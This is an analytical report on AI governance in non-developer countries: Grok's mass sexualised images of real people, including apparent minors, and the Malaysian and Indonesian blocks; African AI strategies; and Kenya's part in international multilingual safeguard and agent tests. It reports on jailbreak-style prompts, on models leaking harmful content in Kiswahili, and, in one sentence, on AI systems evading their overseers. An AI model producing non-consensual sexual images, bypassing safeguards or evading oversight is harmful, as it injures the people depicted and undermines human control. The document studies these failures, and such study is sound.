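Users of X, the social network that xAI owns, can tag Grok's account in a conversation, and it replies in public. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav. Its use surged two days later, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

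*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok made it much easier to make and share sexual fakes of real people. This used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. With Grok, a user could do all of this with one public request, which also left the evidence in plain view.

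Researchers could therefore measure the problem without xAI's help. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. In 53 per cent of the images, people wore minimal clothing, and about 2 per cent of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

Two larger estimates followed. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them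 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65 per cent of the sample, which suggests that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in that period.

The second figure is higher partly because the Center counted men and children as well as women, and included people in swimwear or underwear whatever their pose. Neither method could establish whether the person shown had consented, so both figures estimate sexualised images, not victims. The Center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in the sample. With so few cases, sampling error alone could shift the estimate by about a fifth in either direction, and guessing ages from pictures adds further error. The true number was still almost certainly in the thousands.

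### Dates and legal grounds

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) announced an investigation on 3 January. It said that creating and spreading such images was an offence under Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which prohibits sending obscene or indecent content over a network. X was not licensed as a service provider in Malaysia, but MCMC said the platform still had to meet local safety standards (Chee, 2026, *MCMC Investigating Harm On X Over Alleged Generative AI Misuse*).

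MCMC sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad images. MCMC found the replies insufficient because they did not address the risks in the tool's design, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). On 11 January, MCMC restricted access to Grok until X put "effective safeguards" in place, particularly for content involving women and children. The communications minister later told Parliament that internet providers had to block both the website and the mobile app, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

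Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs blocked Grok on 10 January, three days after publicly threatening to cut off both Grok and X. In its 7 January warning, the ministry said that an initial check had found no adequate controls in Grok against pornographic images based on real photographs (VOI, *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*). *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* (Ashri, 2026), an article for the newspaper Kompas, gives the legal basis as Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation, which requires anyone who runs an online service to ensure that it does not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content.

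| Government | First known official step | Strongest known step in January |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 3 January: notice to X and xAI | 11 January: block |
| Indonesia | 7 January: threat to cut off Grok and X | 10 January: block |
| Britain | 5 January: contact with X | 12 January: formal investigation |
| European Union | Unknown | 26 January: formal investigation |
| United States | By 12 January: senators' request that Apple and Google remove the apps | By 22 January: investigation |

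Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to take action against Grok, according to Fortune (2026). They were the first to restrict it, but other governments were asking questions at about the same time. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X before Indonesia issued its warning and gave the company until 9 January to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). Officials in all these countries learned of the problem within days of one another, but some could act on it sooner than others.

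### Why neither government needed special access

Officials in Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur could read the same posts as xAI's engineers, and they could test Grok themselves by uploading a photograph of a willing colleague. Most governments had no such access to Claude Mythos and could only read about its abilities.

People who use a deployed AI system, or who appear in its output, usually encounter its failures before any regulator does. On X, women whose photographs Grok had altered were complaining publicly by 5 January. A country that only uses AI can therefore notice such failures as early as one that builds it. It may have an advantage when the harm depends on a local language or local standards of decency, which a developer in California may not know well.

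However, the argument depends on someone noticing the harm and publicizing it. By 22 January, MCMC had recorded only 17 reports or complaints about Grok, while outside researchers were counting millions of images. If Grok had made all its images in private chats, Malaysian officials might have had little evidence beyond those 17 reports.

Malaysia and Indonesia also already had laws they could use. The relevant provisions apply regardless of how the content was made, so officials did not have to show how xAI had trained Grok or which safeguard had failed. MCMC argued that even though users had written the requests, the companies could be liable because they "retain control over Grok's design, deployment, moderation mechanisms, and risk-mitigation measures", as Bernama quotes it.

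Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, was less useful for this purpose than a Malaysian law from 1998. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic, users can share them with one another, or the chatbot searched the internet to make them. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, but not the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate app and website.

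Finally, both governments could enforce their decisions without xAI's cooperation. Internet providers have to obey the orders of the country they operate in, even when the company they are blocking has no office there.

### Why these two countries moved so quickly

Market size may help explain Indonesia's block, but it does not by itself explain how quickly governments acted. Indonesia had 25.2 million X accounts in early 2025, the third-largest number of any country, according to figures that Ashri cites. Many of its citizens were exposed to the images, and X had a reason to want access back. But Malaysia, a much smaller market, acted one day later, while the European Union, which is larger than either, opened its investigation more than two weeks after Indonesia's block.

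Indonesia and Malaysia decided to block Grok within about a day of each other, despite their different legal traditions. Malaysia inherited its common law from Britain, and Indonesia's civil law derives largely from the Netherlands. But both countries had a broad prohibition on obscene content and an official body that could order a block without first going to court. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom must persuade a court that blocking is appropriate and proportionate, and can ask only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance.

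This difference reflects a political choice about executive power. Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. Indonesia's government has long policed pornography online, and had already fined X 80 million rupiah (about $5,000) for moderating it too slowly. The power that let the ministry stop Grok in three days could also be used against lawful speech. Musk called the blocking of Grok censorship. A country that requires a judge's approval accepts some delay to protect against that abuse.

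Being a consuming country does little to explain why Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, since others in the same position did not block Grok in the first days. India sent X a letter, while neighbouring Singapore held talks with the company and relied on Singapore's existing online safety codes. Having no domestic developer may still have made the decision easier, because a block would not hurt a local company. Grok was also easy to replace. Blocking a model that runs hospital software or detects bank fraud would have harmed Indonesia and Malaysia far more, and both governments might have waited longer.

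### The limits of a block

The blocks came after most of the known damage. Both large estimates count only images made up to 8 January, before Indonesia acted. That day, X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images produced. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

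Indonesia's block was also incomplete. Kompas journalists could still use Grok on its website and on X on the morning of 12 January, although only paying users could freely make images. Ashri suggests that the block had not yet taken full effect and that some people were using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Many Indonesian users complained that X's private messages had stopped working. The minister had not specified which Grok services the order covered.

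A block that works also removes harmless uses. Earlier research that Fontana and colleagues cite found that people mostly ask Grok on X for information, help checking claims and support in debates. A block also cannot protect citizens from users abroad. Someone in another country could still ask Grok to undress an Indonesian woman, and the block would make it harder for her to find out.

On 14 January X added further restrictions on using Grok to undress real people in images. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were in force by then, but Ofcom had also opened its investigation and American senators had called for the apps' removal, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, noted that X had applied its measures globally, so Singapore got the new restrictions without blocking anything, though its neighbours' pressure may have helped.

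Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, after a meeting at which X "confirmed" that the safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). MCMC promised to continue monitoring but did not mention testing the safeguards itself. A day earlier, the minister had told Parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to make sexually explicit images. On the same day, Conger and colleagues reported that X's restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

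Indonesia asked for more in writing, and X gave it a commitment that included technical safeguards and limits on access to risky features, as INP Polri's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp’s Compliance Commitment* (2026) reports. Access to Grok resumed on 1 February under supervision. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

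The repair was incomplete, and Grok continued to produce intimate images of real people. Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million of Grok's public conversations, including 50,041 with images they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely cases of users requesting and receiving such images, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent. The figure is 2.94 per cent without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person shown. The images appeared throughout the five weeks. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets, although the model's labels for public figures were often wrong.

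These percentages are far below January's, but the definitions differ. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok complied, whereas the January studies counted sexualised images of any origin. Fontana's team also did not separate users by country, so their results do not rule out that X applied stricter filters in Malaysia and Indonesia. If it did not, the minister's assurance to Parliament was wrong.

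Regulators could have checked this at little expense, using ordinary accounts. MCMC could have sent the same hundred requests, with photographs of consenting adults, to Grok on X, in the app and on the website, before and after the company's fix. Testing for images of children in this way would have risked a crime, but a high failure rate with adults would have been reason enough to keep the block in place.

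Slower investigations can uncover things that a block does not. Ofcom used its legal powers to demand information from X, and found that accounts that had not passed age checks could view some pornography that was supposed to require them. X fixed the fault, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, without a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was also undecided in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under that law assessed Grok. The EU has since banned AI tools that undress people, but Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help more than firm enforcement of the old ones.

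Blocking works only on a service that a company runs centrally, so it would do little against an open-weight image model. Officials must also be able to connect a harm to a product. Grok's name was on every image it posted, whereas a bank that loses money to an AI-assisted intruder may never learn which model the intruder used. Before the first such attack, the bank's customers and regulator would see nothing, however dangerous the model already was.

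## Which risks African governments name in their AI strategies

Indonesia and Malaysia could act against Grok because its harm was visible and their laws already covered it. Responses to dangers that have not yet appeared depend more on what officials expect. The best public record of those expectations is usually the national AI strategy, which sets out what a government wants from AI and how it plans to manage it. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined these strategies in Africa, where every country is a consuming country. They concluded that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety.

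### How the study rated speeches and strategies

Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union, the bloc of 55 African states, issued between 2023 and 2026. They also collected AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. They read each document in full and rated it by hand because they judged the texts too few and too varied to sort by topic with software.

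The study rated each strategy on four points. Tone could be enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", which meant treating AI as a development tool that needs managing. Development emphasis measured how far a strategy presents AI as a way to transform the economy and public services. The safety rating measured how prominent risks and governance were, and "framework depth" measured how specific the plans were for institutions, monitoring and enforcement. For the speeches, the study also sorted governments into "Development Champions", who say little about risk, "Governance Advocates", who stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers", who combine the two.

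The study distinguishes proximate from structural risks. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions. Structural risks are longer-term. A few states or companies could gain great power through AI, democratic accountability and human oversight could weaken, or advanced systems could pursue goals at odds with human welfare. A government can partly manage proximate risks through its own laws, but structural risks require international cooperation. Proximate risks can also add to structural ones, since widespread disinformation can weaken the institutions that hold powerful companies to account.

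### Every strategy stresses development, but only some stress safety

Iluobe and Selvan rated all fourteen strategies High for development. Nigeria's strategy links AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's presents the country as a future hub for the continent. For safety, the two researchers rated only Morocco and Nigeria High, and six of the thirteen countries Low. The table shows the nine countries for which they rated both a strategy and speeches.

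| Country | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-High | Medium-High |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-High | Medium |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-High | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-High | Low |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-High |
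| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low |

Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, and it is the only one whose speeches were rated below High on development. This may be partly because a body outside the economic ministries took up the subject. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Morocco's National Human Rights Council published a report on AI and citizenship that argued for building human rights protections into systems from the start. A scientific committee then began work on its recommendations.

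Nigeria's AI strategy contains a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a 2023 Nigerian bill that calls for risk assessment but, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not divide risks into levels, so a regulator could not tell from it which systems need the strictest checks.

Côte d'Ivoire received a Low rating for safety in both its strategy and its speeches. Its strategy received a "Substantive" rating for depth, the same as Morocco's. The government had made fairly specific plans for AI but gave risk little space in them.

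In four of the nine countries, speeches rated lower on safety than the strategy, and they rated higher only in South Africa. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said "Our slumber worries me more than AI". A leader trying to attract investment has less reason to dwell on dangers than an official drafting a policy. Strategies also tend to promise more than governments can deliver, as Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge, so the speeches may be the better guide to what leaders intend to do.

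When governments did discuss safety, they mostly named disinformation, data privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of concentrated power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The broad contrast between countries like Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire is probably reliable, but the smaller differences are less so. There are about three speeches per government on average, so one unusual speech could change a rating. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether a second reader would have given the same ratings, or which passages each rating was based on.

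Iluobe and Selvan's text also does not match their tables in places. The text groups Ethiopia with the countries focused on adoption, puts Nigeria in the middle and lists South Africa among those most concerned with governance. But in the ratings of strategies, Ethiopia is level with Kenya, Nigeria is at the top, and South Africa is below Ghana and Rwanda. The text matches the ratings of speeches much better, so they were probably describing those without saying so. They also count twelve countries' strategies in one place and thirteen in another.

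A more serious problem is that the study gives no figures for its main finding, the neglect of structural risks. Its safety rating combines structural and proximate risks, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributes to Nigeria's High rating. The sorting of risks is also open to dispute. Iluobe and Selvan cite the problems of "platform power" and "data colonialism" in Kenya's strategy as examples of attention to proximate risks, although both concern the power of foreign companies. They match structural risks to the "socioeconomic and environmental" part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, but count disruption to jobs as proximate.

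The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) discusses some structural risks. It warns that AI developed abroad may undermine national sovereignty, and that military systems could wrongly predict a conflict and lead each side to arm against the other. It also cites a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that calls on states to keep AI under human control. But these passages take up little of a long document that is mostly about development, and its list of main risks does not include advanced systems acting against human intentions. Iluobe and Selvan's description of structural risks as "peripheral" in African policy is therefore fairer than their conclusion that existing strategies seem to give such risks "no attention at all", which goes too far.

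### Are African strategies unusual?

Iluobe and Selvan did not rate any countries that build frontier AI for comparison, though they accept that Africa is not alone in putting adoption first. According to the African Union, 67 countries produced AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, which largely concerned competitiveness, private companies, research and skills. The United States has a similar emphasis. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed an order to remove barriers to AI development, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

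Governments outside Africa also address familiar harms. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) summarises a comparison of EU, American and Chinese rules, all of which addressed transparency, bias and effects on society. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, made up about 3.5 per cent of the AI risks that news media in different countries mentioned.

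Leaving a risk out of a national AI strategy may do more harm in Africa than in the United States. Even if the American AI Action Plan didn't mention a dangerous AI capability, the US government's testing institute could still look for it. In a country without such an institute, officials may have no reason to look for the capability unless the strategy mentions it.

Prabhakar and colleagues offer a better way to make the comparison. They tie every score to the legal or policy provision that supports it and record what evidence is missing. They applied this method to China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, but not to any country in Africa or Latin America. Scoring Nigeria and Britain in the same way would help show how much of the pattern is specific to countries that use frontier AI but don't build it.

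There seems to be no equivalent study of Latin America or South-East Asia. The closest is Okolo and Raji's comparison of regional documents, which shows how the documents handle risk but not how much attention each government gives it. They find that the Santiago Declaration, which 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries supported in 2023, does not divide risks into categories. The guide from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, is organised around risk and includes templates for assessing it. ASEAN has since added guidance on generative AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

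Even within Africa, the choice of countries could affect the result. Okolo and Raji list thirteen African countries that had strategies or draft policies by July 2025, but Iluobe and Selvan's sample includes only nine of them, leaving out Algeria, Lesotho, Mauritius and Tunisia.

### Why governments leave some risks out

Poverty does not seem to be the main reason some African AI strategies say little about risk, though a government short of clinics and electricity may reasonably leave AI safety for later. Ethiopia and Rwanda are poorer than Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire, yet their strategies rated much higher on safety. Naming a risk in a document also takes very little money or staff, so scarcity better explains why a country has no testing team than why its strategy doesn't mention a danger.

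Existing law explains more of the pattern. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* counts 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Officials who already enforce these laws can extend them to AI, and the African Union calls putting existing laws fully into effect a "crucial first step". Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, also expect data protection law to play a key role in regulating AI. No ministry has a comparable law against the concentration of power in a foreign AI company. Existing law is a weaker explanation for why governments mention job losses, since few laws deal with them directly, but job losses do have identifiable victims who vote.

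Iluobe and Selvan also suggest that technology companies steer governments away from safety. They cite research by Khanal and colleagues (2025) on how large firms influence which issues governments prioritise, but they offer no evidence that a company changed an African strategy. Kenya is a partial counterexample because its strategy criticises the power of platforms, even though Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme there in 2024. A researcher could test the claim by comparing strategy drafts from before and after companies commented on them.

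Other outsiders have influenced the documents more visibly, but mostly in what they include. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the final version recommends several of UNESCO's tools. Its list of AI security threats cites a British government paper. In Guinea, the UN Development Programme worked on the national strategy with the consultant Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, who describes African digital strategies as underfunded in an interview in Ecofin Agency's *Africa Risks Becoming a Testing Ground, Not a Builder* (2026).

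A shortage of local researchers probably contributes too. The African Union says Africa invests very little in AI research and does not appear in the citations of leading journals. Experts in the diaspora, universities and civil society groups do much of the work on African AI safety, so ministries may have few specialists of their own to consult. Expertise outside government does not automatically reach the people who write policy. South Africa has more organisations working on AI than any other African country, by a count the African Union cites, but its strategy rated only Medium on safety.

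The press does not always fill this gap. DW Akademie's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026) found that journalists in the two countries often misunderstood AI and that editors resisted stories about it. Coverage tended to promise development or warn of exploitation by large technology firms, with little detail about the effects in Africa. allAfrica's *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa* examined 724 articles from 26 English-speaking African countries, published in 2022 and 2023, and found that hype and Western values shaped the reporting. An official who relies on the news could therefore fail to learn which AI risks apply to a local bank or hospital.

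None of these explanations works well for surveillance. The risk is already present, but it is not among those that Iluobe and Selvan say governments mention most. At least 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built systems that use AI-powered cameras and facial recognition, according to CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. A government that can buy these systems has the money to write about their dangers, but doing so would mean criticising its own purchase. The African Union, which does not run national police forces, does warn of unlawful surveillance.

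### Whose idea of safety counts

Some African researchers would say that Iluobe and Selvan are looking for the wrong things. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that powerful states focus on the technical side of AI safety and may overlook AI's social and economic effects. The paper counts serious threats to people and the environment as AI safety problems, whatever their technical cause.

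Its list of risks therefore includes several that safety institutes rarely test for. AI could take over customer service and data work that foreign companies now send to Africa. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association. Data centres need water, which is scarce in much of the continent. Discarded computer equipment pollutes places such as the Agbogbloshie dump in Ghana, though how much of this waste comes from AI is unknown. Only 11 African countries have national rules on electronic waste. The paper also lists dependence on American and Chinese suppliers, AI-assisted weapons and faked sexual images of women.

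The African Union's strategy also defines risk broadly, though in different terms from Iluobe and Selvan. Most of the risks it names do not involve power-seeking AI. It lists gender inequality, job losses, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property as "structural risks". It has separate headings for environmental risks and for risks to African values, such as the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental risks to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it caused by foreign companies.

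*Astra* (2026), a framework for AI risks in India, criticises the MIT repository, which Iluobe and Selvan use to support their categories, as mainly Western and commercial. It also reports the World Bank's view that in poorer countries the harm is often a lost benefit, as when a welfare system misses households that qualify for help. A test for hacking skills would not detect this problem, because it involves no attack.

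However, a broader definition of AI safety makes it harder to set priorities. An institute with ten staff cannot study electronic waste, welfare errors and cyber-attacks equally well, and if everything harmful counts as a safety issue, the term gives little help in choosing between them. A broad definition can also miss risks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* mentions "loss of control" in a heading, but the examples below it are of terrorists seizing weapons or mercenaries using AI without oversight, not of AI systems evading the people in charge of them, which British testers observed in 2026.

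### A blind spot or a reasonable priority?

African governments have good reason to say little about some structural risks, since a ministry in Abidjan cannot change how a company in San Francisco trains its models. Iluobe and Selvan reply that choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse, so governments that stay out of the discussion now will have to follow rules made by others. That is a good reason to take part, but participating may not give them much influence. A report by the Nairobi organisation The Lawyers Hub and the French development agency, described by iAfrica (2026), found that Africa's regulatory capacity had grown significantly without bringing meaningful influence over global AI rules.

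The neglect of dependence on foreign models is harder to defend, because governments can reduce this risk at home. When an American order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, African governments learned of the withdrawal from the news. A strategy could require each ministry to list the services that rely on a foreign model and name a replacement for each. This would take officials' time but no computing power or access to a frontier developer.

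Governments could also take a modest step to prepare for unfamiliar abilities in frontier models. Most strategies that discuss safety already mention cybersecurity, so officials can act on a model like Mythos without first settling the dispute over definitions. They need an office that developers and foreign institutes can contact, with someone who understands the warning and can pass it to the central bank or the electricity company. The African Union's strategy proposes a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, which could do this for states too small to staff their own office. OECD (2026) reports that the strategy will be implemented from 2025 to 2030, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found in 2025 that the continent still had no dedicated centre for AI safety research and policy.

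## Kenya, the network of safety institutes and tests designed abroad

Kenya is the only African member of the international network in which national AI safety institutes develop tests together. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and in late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenyan staff write test tasks for the network and judge how models behave in Kiswahili, but other members run the models.

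### Members and what they share

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of the network's three joint tests to work out what each of its ten members did. Germany and Italy backed the network at the Seoul summit but are not members. India is not a member either.

| Member | Joint tests it led or co-led | Joint tests in which it ran models | Part in the July 2025 agent test |
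|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Led the work on fraud and data leakage |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | Led the cybersecurity work |
| United States | 1 | 1 | None |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | Translated tasks and judged results in Japanese |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| France | 0 | 1 | Wrote new tasks and ran its own variations |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Ran its own variations |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | Ran cybersecurity tests |
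| Canada | 0 | 0 | Translated tasks and judged results in Farsi |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | Wrote ten tasks, translated tasks and judged results in Kiswahili |

At the first meeting, members chose to work on AI-generated content, foundation model testing and risk assessments for advanced systems, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya News Agency reports that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called the network "a global platform for technical expertise". Members share test questions, translations, scoring guides and results, but the published record does not show them sharing unreleased models or confidential findings. There is also no sign that membership gave Kenya advance notice of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

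Kenya's role in the network's tests has grown. In the multilingual test of February 2025, its staff only judged and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agent test that July, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test does not in itself give a country control over what the network tests, how it scores the results or whether the work continues.

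Canada, like Kenya, has no recorded model runs, so poverty does not fully explain this division of work. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the reports may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than that of others. With computing power and staff time, Kenya could probably repeat the multilingual test on its own, since both models were open-weight and Singapore published the prompts and scoring measures in a toolkit.

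### Does Kenya have a working institute?

Sources conflict on whether Kenya already has an AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues report that it has one with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, though they found no record of the institute having its own computing power. But *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says that under the 2025–2030 national strategy Kenya will only "potentially" develop such an institute. The summary of the strategy held by the OECD calls more vaguely for "AI risk and safety mechanisms".

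The reports on the multilingual and agent tests credit the same four Kenyans. Two of them, Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie, also co-wrote a research paper in February 2026, where they listed their affiliations as technology firms and an organisation called Action Lab, not a government institute. They may have worked for the institute part-time or as outside experts, though authors do not always list every post. No budget or staff total seems to be public. Kenya most likely has a small team that does real work for the network, but not an institute with its own funding and computers like Britain's.

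Stable funding may be hard to find. According to the International Science Council (2026), foreign grants and multinational companies pay for most AI research in Kenya. An institute that relied on them might have to stop work when a grant ended or test the products of a company that funded it.

Kenya's government set up a cabinet committee on 30 June 2026 to steer the national AI strategy, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. A proposed AI law would add an advisory committee on emerging risks and sort AI systems by the danger they pose, according to the consultancy EY (2026). These committees could ask for tests, but other bodies would have to carry them out.

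### Safeguards in ten languages

In the network's pilot test in November 2024, Britain, the United States and Singapore examined Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili (Kiswahili).

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get round the safeguards. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. A third AI model judged the same answers so that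 the institutes could see how far to trust automated scoring.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. On privacy, however, the two models scored about 8 and 14 per cent lower in English than in the best other language.

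In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points in some categories. The published report conceals which model did better, so a Kenyan hospital choosing a chatbot cannot use the finding. The models also sometimes gave a warning in Kiswahili and then some of the harmful information anyway.

The AI judge disagreed with the human judges most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of answers) and Telugu (15 per cent), and on no more than 5 per cent of answers in Kiswahili. These figures are approximate because the main results come from a single run in each language and most languages had few human judges.

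### Agents handling fraud and private data

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the network's third. For the part led by Singapore, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Each model attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The set of languages now included Hindi but no longer included Cantonese or Malay.

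Some tasks were harmful in themselves, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were ordinary jobs that the agent could do unsafely, for example by sending private information to the wrong one of two people with the same name. The tools only simulated these actions, so no real person could lose money or data.

The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and its pass rate ranged from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23 per cent, with a range of 14 to 35. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because the larger model did better in it. The results showed no consistent pattern across the other languages. With so few tasks, a difference of two percentage points represents only about three of them.

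These pass rates are much lower than those in the multilingual test, but the models and tasks were different. Low scores also reflect a mixture of unsafe and incompetent behaviour, because agents could fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to finish one. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

Automated scoring was less reliable for agents. One AI judge disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the AI judges were usually more lenient than people. If Kenya relied on them to save money, it could overestimate how safely an agent behaves in Kiswahili.

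Adan and colleagues observe that the scoring tools worked worst in the languages of countries with the least control over those tools, though they do not claim that one caused the other. The multilingual test gives reason to doubt a causal link, because the AI judge did worst in Japanese, even though Japan co-led the test, and comparatively well in Kiswahili.

By October 2026 Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise by the whole network. Some members continued in smaller groups. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents leak data in 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. A country that cannot run models itself may do no testing at all during a break in the joint tests.

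### Do tests designed elsewhere work in Africa?

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that tests designed and checked in Western settings can miss routes to severe harm in Africa. They focus on sudden harm that would not have happened without frontier AI. To count as severe, it must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its annual economic output.

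The safety policies of leading developers set the economic threshold for a catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars. In a hypothetical example, a loss of $200 billion would be about 150 per cent of Kenya's annual output of about $130 billion and 20 times its foreign reserves of $10 billion. Recovery might require an international bailout lasting decades. The same loss would be about 6 per cent of Britain's annual output of about $3.6 trillion, and Britain could borrow to recover.

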